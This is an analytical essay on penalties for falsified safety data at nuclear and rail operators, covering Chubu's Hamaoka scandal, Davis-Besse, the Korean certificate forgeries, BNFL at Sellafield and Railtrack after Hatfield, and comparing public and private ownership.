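The committee did not link the two top executives directly to the manipulation. But the executives had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). This pressure resembles that on Coffee's hypothetical middle manager, who breaks the law because he fears missing a target more than he fears prosecutors.

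### What happened to Chubu

The NRA suspended its review in December 2025, and Chubu disclosed the misconduct on 5 January 2026. Nine days later the NRA formally ordered the company to report on the facts and causes. On 14 September the president, Kingo Hayashi, and Katsuno, by then chairman, announced that they would resign. Akihisa Mizuno, a senior adviser and another former president, left as well.

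On 25 September Chubu withdrew both applications, ending more than ten years of review without approval. The NRA told Jiji Press that no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of misconduct, according to *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. The new president, Minoru Yasui, says the company will consider applying again once it has recalculated the earthquake estimates and regained some trust.

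Chubu's largest cost was a special loss of about ¥380 billion, which it announced on 29 October after writing down assets whose future had become uncertain. It now expected to lose ¥21.5 billion over the year, after previously forecasting a profit of ¥160 billion, as Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026).

The industry ministry ordered Chubu on 6 November to improve its operations and submit a plan for preventing a repeat, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu had chosen not to contest the order. Its plan of 26 November contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will check whether the company carries them out. The plan also deals with two other scandals, in which Chubu made improper claims for decommissioning costs and a subsidiary overcharged electricity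 customers.

On the same day, the company penalised 13 people and asked two employees to resign, as CNA reported in *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. Because Katsuno had already left, the company could only ask him to return half of six months' pay. It did not penalise Hayashi because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

The fraud also ended a lawsuit that 31 residents had filed against Chubu in 2011 to stop Hamaoka from operating. In October 2026 the Shizuoka District Court condemned the company for obtaining the NRA's assessment by deception, but it dismissed the case because the plant was no longer expected to restart. The residents got no ruling on whether the plant was safe, Jiji Press reported. The court ordered Chubu to pay half the costs.

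### Why there was no fine

The false applications do not seem to have been punishable by a fine. According to Jiji Press, Japan's reactor law had no provision that let the NRA file a criminal complaint over false statements in an application. The ministry's order under the Electricity Business Act required a plan but no payment. By early December 2026, neither the NRA nor the ministry had announced a fine.

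The NRA decided on 27 May to consider criminal penalties for false applications. Under its proposal, it could refer such applications to investigators, taking into account how malicious the conduct was, and both companies and individuals could face prosecution. It hopes a bill will be submitted to parliament in the 2027 ordinary session, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The new penalties could not apply to Chubu's past conduct, because Japan's constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

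Nobody prominent appears to have called for nationalising Chubu, though some opponents wanted it out of nuclear power. *Shimbun Akahata* argued that the company was unfit to run a reactor and should dismantle Hamaoka, and the residents' lawyers said they would ask an appeal court to order this. Taking over the whole company would have been an odd response, since Chubu was solvent and the fraud concerned one plant. Withdrawing its permission to run that plant was a much more realistic threat than it usually is for a power company, because Hamaoka had generated nothing since 2011 and nobody would have lost electricity.

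### Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy was penalised under a legal system that did allow fines and prosecution. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary asked to keep Davis-Besse running until its refuelling stop the following spring, and assured the NRC that its earlier inspections had been adequate. But deposits of boric acid had hidden part of the lid from the inspectors.

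NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor but then agreed, based on false information, to let it run until 16 February 2002. The commission's inspector general later found that the staff had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of an American football. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. NRC staff later estimated the chance of core damage over the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000.

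The reactor did not restart until March 2004. In 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and the company paid it. In January 2006 the subsidiary signed a deferred prosecution agreement in which it accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The agreement was worth $28 million, of which $4.3 million went to community projects. Juries convicted two former employees, who received probation, and acquitted a contractor.

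### Fines and the cost of lost operation

| | Chubu Electric | FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| Operation lost | Restart review begins again; reactors idle since 2011 | About 25 months |
| Reported cost | ¥380 billion special loss | About $600 million in repairs and replacement power |
| Fines and settlement | None | $33.45 million |
| Fines as a share of that cost | 0% | About 6% |

Chubu's cost is based mostly on an accounting estimate of what its idle assets are now worth, while FirstEnergy paid for a new reactor lid and replacement electricity. Chubu may lose more if the delay is long. TEPCO estimates that a working reactor adds about ¥100 billion a year to its income. Hamaoka's two units are slightly smaller, so each year without them may cost Chubu roughly ¥150–200 billion, if the NRA would have approved them.

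Losing a reactor hurts an operator much more than a fine, but fines still matter because an honest operator may lose its reactor too. If the true ground motion at Hamaoka is so high that strengthening the plant is uneconomic, Chubu would have had to write off the reactors even if it had told the truth from the start. FirstEnergy likewise had to replace the damaged lid whatever it told the NRC. These losses result from the earthquake hazard and the acid corrosion, and an operator that lies has a chance of avoiding or postponing them.

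By a rough estimate, FirstEnergy's penalties were only slightly more than the revenue it earned from the delay. The reactor ran for 47 days past the end-of-year deadline and could have generated about a million megawatt-hours in that time. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, this would have brought in about $30 million. By Coffee's rule, penalties of this size would deter a similar lie only if the company was almost sure of being caught.

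FirstEnergy's later conduct does not suggest that the agreement reformed it. In 2021 the parent company signed another agreement, for $230 million, over bribes it had paid to get a state subsidy for Davis-Besse and a second nuclear plant. Bribery is a different offence from misleading a safety regulator, but Coffee's doubts about such agreements apply here too.

### Whether to punish falsification when nobody is hurt

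The case for doing so starts with regulators' reliance on operators' data. The NRA reviews calculations that operators submit and rarely has the means to repeat them all. Even after the Hamaoka scandal, it refused an opposition member's request to run its own check analysis, Shimbun Akahata reported in November 2026. False data therefore undermine every other safety measure, and the harm is done once the operator submits them, whether or not an earthquake follows. The same is true outside nuclear power, as with PG&E's falsified pipeline records.

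Punishing operators only for harm would also make punishment depend too much on luck. The NRC estimated that a reactor in Davis-Besse's condition had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in a year, so on average more than 160 such reactors could run for a year for each one that damaged its core. The operator of that reactor would probably be unable to pay the damages, as TEPCO was. A fine for the false statement avoids both problems.

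The main argument against harsh penalties is that they discourage people from reporting falsified data. An engineer who finds a colleague's false calculation from five years ago may keep quiet if reporting it could send the colleague to prison and cost the company billions. The regulator would then lack the correct figure, which is worse for safety than leaving an old lie unpunished.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell addressed this problem in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the penalty for a discovered falsification is ¥100 billion and the chance of discovery is one in four. A company that stays silent expects to pay ¥25 billion. If the state charges slightly less than that to a company that reports itself, reporting is cheaper. Deterrence hardly changes, because a company considering falsification still expects to pay about ¥25 billion. The state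 saves the cost of investigating companies that come forward, and companies that dislike risk benefit from paying a fixed sum instead of risking the full penalty. The objection therefore applies to a harsh penalty that isn't reduced for companies that report themselves. If the state doubles the full penalty, it can double the reduced one too, and companies will still report.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic calculation includes only the penalty, but a nuclear operator that confesses also has other costs. Suppose that correcting the data would cost Chubu ¥100 billion in delays and extra construction, whether it confessed or the NRA found out. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected cost of staying silent is ¥25 billion plus a quarter of the fine. Even if the state does not fine a company that confesses, Chubu would come forward only if the fine for concealment were more than ¥300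 billion. In general, if q is the chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed the cost of correction multiplied by (1 − q)/q.

On this reasoning, Japan had the worst arrangement for encouraging confession. With no fine for a false application, Chubu was better off staying silent unless discovery was certain or waiting would make the correction much more expensive. Its behaviour fits this. Although it faced no criminal penalty for the false applications and had received internal warnings for years, it still rewrote data when officials began asking questions.

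A fine of ¥300 billion is more than many operators could pay and more than most courts would impose. Raising the chance of discovery is usually better. If that chance rises from one in four to one in two, the necessary fine falls to ¥100 billion. Informants exposed both Chubu in 2025 and TEPCO in 2000, so protecting them probably does more than adding inspectors to look at the same selected curves. Japan's former regulator failed to protect the TEPCO informant, whose name it gave to the company.

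Companies should also lose access to the reduced penalty once the regulator begins asking questions, because otherwise they will wait until then to claim it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy deals with this by waiving the punitive part of a fine only for violations that a company finds on its own, discloses within 21 days and corrects promptly. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained from the violation. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if they had recently faced enforcement and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Environmental violations are often cheaper to fix than a reactor's earthquake design, so a similar policy may work less well for nuclear plants.

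The leniency has to cover individuals as well. A smaller penalty for Chubu would have meant little to the head of the civil engineering department, whose job and reputation were at stake. The law should also separate lies from mistakes, or engineers will have reason to record as little as possible. The NRA's proposal partly does this by considering malice, but the published accounts of it mention no reduced penalties for operators or employees who come forward.

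## Operators the state already owned: Korean and British nuclear companies

Chubu and FirstEnergy belonged to private investors and stood to lose money by telling the truth. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, managers of a state-owned operator have less reason to cut costs at the expense of quality because they keep less of the savings. But two state-owned nuclear companies also had false safety records. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP) accepted parts with forged certificates for almost ten years, and workers at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) falsified measurements for about three years.

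### Forged certificates at Korean reactors

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) runs all of South Korea's nuclear reactors (23 in 2012) and is a subsidiary of Korea Electric Power (KEPCO), in which the state holds a majority. On 5 November 2012 the energy ministry announced that eight of KHNP's suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 parts delivered since 2003, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. None of the parts was critical to safety. Most were in two reactors at the Yonggwang plant, now called Hanbit, and both reactors shut down while KHNP replaced the parts.

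A more serious forgery came to light in May 2013, when an anonymous informant led inspectors to control cables that had failed safety tests but received certificates anyway. These cables carry signals to the reactor's control systems in an accident. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, South Korea's regulator, stopped two reactors and prevented two others from starting. That left only 13 of the country's 23 reactors running, according to Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013). In June the government warned of "unprecedented" power shortages that summer, Power Magazine reported.

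The regulator was therefore willing to shut down a state-owned operator's reactors when electricity was scarce. But customers, who had no part in the forgery and could not switch to another nuclear operator, bore much of the cost.

State ownership did make it easy to remove the people in charge. The ministry dismissed KHNP's president, Kim Kyun-seop, and said the head of KEPCO's engineering subsidiary would lose his job at a board meeting the next day, according to PI Magazine Asia's *South Korea’s Top Nuclear Plant Operator Sacked*. At Chubu, by contrast, the president announced his resignation eight months after the company disclosed its fraud.

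Power Magazine reported that prosecutors indicted 100 people. They included a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of KEPCO, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Officials also reviewed the test documents for the country's reactors and found that about one in 100 was forged. There were 277 forgeries among 22,000 documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 documents for eight other units, five of them still under construction.

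Outside companies forged the certificates that KHNP disclosed in 2012. They had the same profit motive as any private supplier, and a government that takes over an operator does not take over its suppliers. Managers who gain nothing from a state-owned operator's profits can still gain from bribes, and WISE International (2017), an anti-nuclear publisher, describes bribery as part of the scandal.

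### Copied measurements at British Nuclear Fuels

BNFL, which the British government owned outright, made nuclear fuel from uranium and plutonium oxides at Sellafield in north-west England. The small fuel pellets had to be the right diameter to fit inside metal rods. A machine measured every pellet and rejected any that were the wrong size. Workers then measured a small sample by hand and recorded the results on a computer.

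Some workers skipped the second check and copied figures from an earlier batch. According to *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, a study of the incident, customers in Japan received some pellets of unknown mass and quality as a result. In August 1999 a member of BNFL's quality-control staff noticed similar figures in different batches, and the company reported the problem in September. Copying is easier to detect than Chubu's selective reporting, because the same numbers appear twice in the records.

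Helen Liddell, the energy minister, told Parliament in May 2000 that four of the fuel assemblies affected by the falsification were in Japan, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of debates. Early reports, including one in Nuclear Engineering International, had wrongly said that the falsification did not affect fuel in a shipment bound for Kansai Electric, a Japanese utility.

Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate published its findings on 18 February 2000. It blamed a "systematic management failure" but could not establish why workers had falsified the data. It thought the tedium of the job, the plant's awkward design and the ease of altering the computer records had contributed, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The inspectors judged the fuel safe to use because the machine had already checked every pellet. They also found that falsification had been practically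 routine since 1996 and involved four of the five shifts, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000).

A weaker profit motive would not have prevented the cheating. It saved the workers a boring task, and the inspectors did not find that BNFL had told the workers to do it. Preparations for privatisation cannot explain how the cheating began either, because it started before the government announced its plan to sell part of the company in 1999.

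The inspectorate made 15 recommendations that BNFL had to satisfy. It accepted the company's responses to all of them in December 2000, according to its parent body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). BNFL dismissed four workers, according to a UK Parliament briefing. Its chief executive, John Taylor, resigned in February 2000.

BNFL also lost its customer's trust. Kansai rejected the fuel even though British officials and BNFL managers had travelled to Japan to offer a "sincere apology", Nuclear Engineering International reported. BNFL had to take the fuel back and pay compensation. The Independent reported that the government also ordered a review of a £2.2 billion contract to run the Aldermaston nuclear weapons site, which the Ministry of Defence had recently awarded to a consortium that included BNFL. Kansai could refuse the fuel because it did not depend on the state-owned company,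 an option that households supplied with water or electricity by a state monopoly do not have.

The government had planned to float 49% of BNFL and keep 51%, which would have raised about £1.5 billion, NS Energy reported. According to Hansard, Liddell told Parliament in March 2000 that the sale could not happen before late 2002. The sale never took place, and by summer 2003 the government was reviewing the company's future. BNFL had just reported an annual pre-tax loss of £1.088 billion.

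A House of Commons committee said that BNFL had gone its own way for too long, and that regulators and pressure groups had constrained it more than ministers had. The committee thought the government was gaining a full understanding of the company's operations only as ministers prepared to sell part of it, according to edie's *MPs question the future of BNFL’s nuclear fuel reprocessing*.

Ministers were also inconsistent about their role as owner. In April 2000 Liddell told Parliament "as shareholder" that BNFL's new management had to make substantial changes, Hansard records. A year later an MP asked how many workers, managers and directors BNFL had dismissed or disciplined. Another minister, Peter Hain, replied that this was a matter for the company (Hansard, 2001).

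### Public and private operators under the same rules

Two scandals are too few to show whether public operators are generally worse than private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of public and private American facilities that provide similar services under the same laws. Its clean air data covered 3,102 power plants, about 11% of them publicly owned, and 1,009 hospitals, about 18% publicly owned, from 2000 to 2011. Its drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, 89% of them publicly owned, from 2010 to 2013.

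Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences between states and years, for earlier violations and enforcement, and for local income, poverty and unemployment. They also adjusted for each facility's type and size and each water utility's source of supply.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
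| Serious clean air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of water rules | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of water rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after breaking clean air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Any sanction after breaking clean air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

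The absolute differences are small. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely to break clean air rules in a given year. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation about every 50 years, and one extra monitoring violation every five or six. Monitoring violations include failures to take samples or report results on time, so they resemble what happened at BNFL more than health violations do.

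Regulators who counted only fines might miss the difference in serious violations between public and private plants. If public plants are 20% more likely to commit a serious violation but 20% less likely to be fined for it, their overall chance of a fine is 96% of a private plant's (1.2 × 0.8).

When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports under the clean air rules, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had earlier studied water systems and concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier study did find several differences, and that its results broadly agree with their own after allowing for its different methods.

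### Reactors sold to independent owners

The best-known study of ownership and nuclear safety examined the sale of American reactors by price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power on the open market. From the late 1990s, the utilities sold about half of the country's reactors this way. Most of the sellers were already private, although Americans call them "public utilities", a term for companies that serve the public, whoever owns them. The sales therefore provide little evidence about moving reactors between public and private ownership.

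*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept, and attributed the difference to the sales. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Workers at the sold plants received less radiation, and the plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions. But these events are rare, so Hausman describes the estimates as "noisy".

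Her explanation is that an independent owner loses money whenever its reactor stops. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $720,000 of revenue for each day it is idle. A utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices has less reason to worry about outages. An independent owner therefore profits from maintaining its reactor well, as long as the regulator is willing to shut down an unsafe one.

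The same incentive can also encourage concealment, as it did at Davis-Besse. An unplanned shutdown is much harder to hide than corrosion, so a fall in shutdowns does not show that owners became more honest. Hausman also warns that researchers cannot measure catastrophe risk directly, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

The finding that safety improved may not hold up either. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in this research's data and methods. They found much smaller effects on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence that safety did not clearly get worse is stronger than the evidence that it improved.

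*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), a study of reactors worldwide, found that the effect of electricity market reform on reliability differed widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is only an indirect sign of safety, since a plant can run without interruption while its owner postpones an inspection.

### Why a government may spare its own company

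Konisky and Teodoro attribute their results to the politics of regulation. A private utility can usually pay for a new filter by raising its prices, with a regulator's approval if it is a monopoly. The head of a public utility may first have to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes, so a filter that costs both utilities the same is politically harder for the public one to buy.

A public body can also resist a penalty more easily, because it often has allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress. A regulator that expects such resistance may not think a penalty worth pursuing. The regulator may also depend on the public body's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants.

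Another problem is that a fine may cost a national government nothing if it both owns and regulates the company. If a British regulator had fined BNFL £10 million, the Treasury would have received £10 million, and the company it owned would have been worth £10 million less. If the government had already sold 49% of BNFL, private shareholders would have lost £4.9 million and the state would have gained the same amount.

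The fine could still leave BNFL's managers with less to spend if the Treasury did not replace the money, but they might respond by cutting spending on maintenance. If the Treasury did replace it, the company would have a soft budget constraint and its managers would barely notice the fine. British regulators and courts have nevertheless fined Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs the country's railway tracks.

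A fine on a town's water utility is different because the money goes to another level of government, so the town loses it. But the people who pay may be the same customers who drank the unsafe water, which helps explain why regulators and courts hesitate to impose such fines. Konisky and Teodoro cite evidence that American courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators.

Penalties for individuals avoid this problem. South Korea dismissed KHNP's president and prosecuted former executives, which took no money from the company's customers. But a government may be slow to punish managers who were following its instructions, because a trial could reveal what ministers had asked for.

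### What an independent regulator can repair

An independent regulator can at least decide without regard to the owner's finances. The British inspectorate published a damning report on BNFL while the government was preparing to sell part of the company, and the sale did not go ahead. The Korean regulator shut down reactors shortly before a summer when power shortages were expected. After 2012, Japan's new regulator barred TEPCO, by then under state control, from operating a plant whose income the state needed.

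In 2000, the chief nuclear inspector, Laurence Williams, responded to fears that privatisation would make the industry less safe by telling MPs that he saw "no difference" in how private companies and the public sector behaved (*Inspector tries to allay nuclear safety fear*, Public Finance, 2000). Williams was an experienced inspector, but his view was not a statistical comparison, and recent events at BNFL had shown that his inspectors could miss a great deal.

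Even an independent regulator cannot act on falsification it never discovers. KHNP's suppliers forged certificates for almost a decade, and a BNFL employee noticed the copied measurements before the inspectors did. Random checks might have exposed the Korean forgeries earlier. If one document in 100 is false, an inspector who verifies 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false document. Because a good forgery looks genuine, the inspector would have to ask the laboratory for its original results, or repeat the test if the laboratory might be involved.

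However, more monitoring does not necessarily make an operator more careful. Bizet (2017) studied safety incidents at French nuclear stations owned by the state-controlled company EDF. Closer monitoring by local bodies made the stations better at reporting incidents but had no effect on the care they took to prevent them. Better reporting is still valuable, because a regulator cannot require a repair it does not know is needed.

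A regulator also cannot fund a public operator's compliance or stop a legislature from exempting the operator. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), David Konisky said privatisation was "not the only solution" and suggested stronger incentives and more help for public bodies. For a government that has just taken over an operator, this would mean setting aside a safety budget that ministers cannot later divert to lower prices or debt repayments.

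### Whether the comparison is fair

Supporters of public ownership can reply that no government had taken over KHNP or BNFL to make it safer. South Korea wanted electricity from KHNP, and Britain wanted BNFL to be profitable enough to sell. A government that seized an operator after an accident could choose managers for their safety records, base their pay on inspection results instead of output, and accept that the plant would run less.

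The reply has some force, because a state owner can give up profit that private shareholders usually would not. But the government has to keep to this choice when electricity runs short or its budget is tight. Even after the scandal, the timing of BNFL's sale depended on how the company performed against government targets. A safety mandate would be more believable if a law set it out and the regulator could enforce it against the minister.

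A more serious problem is selection bias, which arises when the groups being compared differed from the start. Public bodies are often providers of last resort, and may run the hospitals and water systems that private companies do not want. Suppose a water system in good condition has one violation every ten years and a decaying one has three, whoever owns it. If 60% of public systems are decaying but only 20% of private ones, public systems will average 2.2 violations and private ones 1.4, so public ownership will look harmful even though it makes no difference.

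Konisky and Teodoro reduce this problem by comparing similar facilities and adjusting for local conditions, but their data do not include the condition of each utility's pipes. Bad pipes cannot easily explain why public utilities more often fail to take samples or publish results, though a shortage of staff might. Hausman's design accounts for any lasting differences between the reactors that utilities sold and those they kept, but it cannot rule out that buyers preferred reactors that were about to improve.

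Takeovers would produce an especially strong selection bias, because governments usually take over operators that are already in trouble. Simply comparing state-owned and private operators would make state control look bad even if it had improved every company taken over. A fairer test would track operators before and after a takeover and compare them with similar operators that stayed private. Neither Hausman nor Konisky and Teodoro tracked private operators through a state takeover.

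## Special administration: Railtrack after Hatfield, and Thames Water

Unlike KHNP and BNFL, which South Korea and Britain already owned when the false records came to light, Railtrack was a private company when Britain took control of it. It had owned the country's railway tracks, signals, bridges and stations since privatisation in the 1990s. On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. In October 2001 a court put Railtrack into special administration, and a year later Network Rail, a new company without shareholders, took over the business. The government is now considering special administration for Thames Water, the country's largest water company.

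### The cracked rail

The train was travelling at 185 km/h when a rail broke up beneath it. Passing wheels had caused rolling contact fatigue, in which clusters of small cracks form at the surface of the rail. According to Rail Engineer, the cracks start at a shallow angle, then turn downwards and grow faster. Because they lie close together, they can interfere with ultrasonic tests, and the rail may shatter instead of snapping cleanly.

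British Rail, Railtrack's state-owned predecessor, had studied the problem in the 1970s. A letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's technical standard did not protect against the problem, according to the engineer Roger Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. Railtrack had scheduled the Hatfield rail for replacement, but the accident happened some months before the planned date, according to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*.

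The official investigation blamed the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, for poor inspection and repair, and Railtrack for poor supervision. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) reports that Railtrack paid its contractors a fixed price and had little idea what work they did for the money. Railtrack had also lost many experienced engineers at privatisation. A manager in charge of quality standards told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". Kemp largely blames privatisation itself, which divided decisions about trains, track and maintenance among many companies and made none of them responsible for the safety of the whole railway.

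### From speed restrictions to insolvency

Railtrack had no register of the condition of its track, so it could not tell which other rails might shatter. It imposed speed restrictions across the network and began replacing rails in large numbers. Delays totalled 7.9 million minutes in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. Railtrack had to pay for the new rails and pay penalties for missing its performance targets.

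The government and the regulators thought the speed restrictions were understandable, but too widespread and too prolonged. They blamed this partly on Railtrack's ignorance of its own track and partly on fear of prosecution if another train crashed. The threat of prison can make managers too cautious, because a manager who might face a manslaughter charge over the next broken rail has good reason to slow trains down, while passengers bear most of the disruption.

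Besides the costs of Hatfield, Railtrack faced an overrun on its upgrade of the West Coast main line. It had signed contracts before it knew how much work was needed, and the expected cost rose from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion. The government, which provided around two-thirds of Railtrack's revenue, brought forward £1.5 billion of future grants in April 2001. In July the company asked for an open-ended commitment lasting three to five years and for a suspension of economic regulation, according to the Department for Transport's *Railtrack Placed in Administration*. The transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused on Friday 5 October.

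### What the court had to find

Two days later Byers petitioned the High Court for a railway administration order. The *Railways Act 1993* (1993) allowed an order if the company was unable, or likely to become unable, to pay its debts. It also allowed one if a minister had certified that it would be appropriate to seek the company's winding-up, for example after an official inspection, and the court considered winding-up just and equitable. Unsafe conduct was not a ground. Hatfield led to a takeover because of what it cost Railtrack, and a richer company could have had the same accident and kept its board. American bank regulators, by contrast, can act before a bank runs out of money.

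The High Court accepted that Railtrack was unable or unlikely to be able to pay its debts. Railtrack's parent company, Railtrack Group, later insisted that neither company had been insolvent on 5 October. Byers's successor, Alistair Darling, replied that Railtrack's barrister had raised no objection in court (Hansard, 2002). The court's finding and Railtrack Group's claim are compatible, because the Act also covers a company that can pay its debts today but is unlikely to be able to later.

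The order was meant to keep the network running and to transfer it to another company as a going concern. Four administrators from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young took control, and the government gave them the money to pay staff, suppliers and lenders. Under the order, nobody could start or continue legal proceedings against Railtrack without the consent of the administrators or the court, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Winsor v Special Railway Administrators of Railtrack Plc* (2002). This restriction covered criminal prosecutions as well as the Rail Regulator's enforcement orders and fines. A fine at that point would in effect have come out of the government's support for the company.

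### The sale to Network Rail

The administrators needed a buyer for a network whose condition nobody knew. The government wanted at least one workable bid, so it had one prepared at a public cost of £26.5 million. The bidder, Network Rail, has members instead of shareholders and puts any surplus back into the railway. No one else bid. A possible rival, Swiftrail, told the National Audit Office that it had held back because of the government's stated preference for that kind of company and the poor quality of Railtrack's data.

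Administration was expensive. By March 2002 the administrators had drawn about £1.8 billion in loans to run the railway and pay their own fees, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Officials who assessed the bid found that the administrators were wary of investing or signing contracts, and that managers had made little progress on controlling costs. The government therefore wanted to end the administration quickly. This gave some bargaining power to Railtrack Group, the parent company, which was not in administration and still owned Railtrack's shares.

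Byers had said in October 2001 that no public money would be used to support the value of the shares. But £300 million of the £500 million that Network Rail paid Railtrack Group was a government grant, which ministers offered only in return for an early exit from administration. According to Hansard (2002), they argued that the grant would pay for itself through savings. Theresa May, then the opposition's transport spokeswoman, cited reports that administration was costing £1 million a day. At that rate, the grant would pay for itself if it shortened the administration by ten months.

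Railtrack Group's shareholders approved the sale in July 2002. They expected to receive about £2.50 a share, including the group's other assets, compared with £2.80 when trading stopped the previous October. Network Rail also took on Railtrack's debt, which Darling put at £7.1 billion and the National Audit Office at £6.3 billion, so lenders kept their claims. As at TEPCO, lenders did better than shareholders, but Railtrack's shareholders lost little in the takeover itself.

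### Why the shareholders lost in court

About 49,000 small shareholders sued the government, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Britain’s Railtrack* (2005). They sought £157 million, MoneyWeek's *Railtrack Shareholders’ Brutal Defeat* reports. They accused Byers of infringing their property rights and of misfeasance in public office, meaning that he had deliberately abused his powers to harm them. They argued that he had engineered the insolvency to avoid paying a fair price for the company.

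The shareholders had some grounds for suspicion. Tom Winsor, the Rail Regulator, had the power to review Railtrack's income early, and he told MPs that ministers had threatened to legislate to stop him. But the High Court rejected the shareholders' claim in October 2005, in *Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another*. Mr Justice Lindsay reasoned that giving a company exactly the funds it is entitled to does not create its insolvency. He also found insufficient evidence that Byers had intended to harm the shareholders financially.

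On this reasoning, a government can refuse more support to an operator that depends on public money, then petition for special administration when the operator runs short. It can't use this approach with a profitable operator that needs no state support.

### The fines for Hatfield

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers, Balfour Beatty's maintenance business and Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liability. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers. In July 2005 Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to breaking health and safety law, and in September a jury convicted Network Rail. The court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. Balfour Beatty's fine was later cut to £7.5 million, according to Building magazine.

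Network Rail's fine did not fall on the shareholders who owned Railtrack at the time of the accident, because they had already sold the company. Network Rail had not existed then, had no shareholders and depended on state support. It spent about £6.3 billion on running and renewing the network in 2003–04, so the fine equalled roughly five hours' spending. If a government wants the former owners to pay for a safety offence, it has to hold back part of the sale price until the trial is over.

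### What changed under Network Rail

The clearest change was in maintenance. In October 2003 Network Rail announced that it would bring all routine maintenance in-house, although it kept using contractors for major renewals. Its own engineers would decide what work the track needed and check that it was done properly, which had been a weakness at Hatfield. Kemp adds that Network Rail replaced and ground rails more intensively than either Railtrack or British Rail had, with a 200% increase in subsidy.

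Costs rose sharply at first. Winsor attributed half the increase to work that Railtrack and earlier owners had neglected, and half to Network Rail's rising unit costs, according to The Independent's *Regulator lambasts Network Rail*. In December 2003 he ordered the company to cut its annual spending to £3.8 billion by 2008–09, still over 30% more than before Hatfield.

Part of the problem was a soft budget constraint. To reassure lenders, the Strategic Rail Authority, a public body, had promised to cover Network Rail's overspending in 2003–04, which Winsor estimated at about £3 billion. The National Audit Office criticised this unconditional support for giving managers no reason to seek value for money. However, managers would lose their bonuses if the company's debt passed a set limit. Network Rail (2004) reported that its debt was £1.3 billion below the level projected in October 2002,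 despite an operating loss of £758 million.

Network Rail's debt later grew to more than £30 billion. Byers had said of his plan, "This is not renationalisation", and for years official statisticians counted Network Rail as a private company. The National Audit Office's *Strategic Rail Authority 2002 2003 accounts* instead treated it as a quasi-subsidiary of the Authority, because the state was its lender of last resort. In September 2014, under new European accounting rules, the statisticians moved Network Rail into the public sector and its debt onto the government's books, although the taxpayer had carried most of the risk since 2002.

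Fatal accidents continued after the change of control. In May 2002, while the administrators were in charge, a train derailed on faulty points at Potters Bar, a few miles from Hatfield, and seven people died. In February 2007 another train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in north-west England. One passenger died, and 28 passengers and two crew members suffered serious injuries, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Rail Accident Report* (2007).

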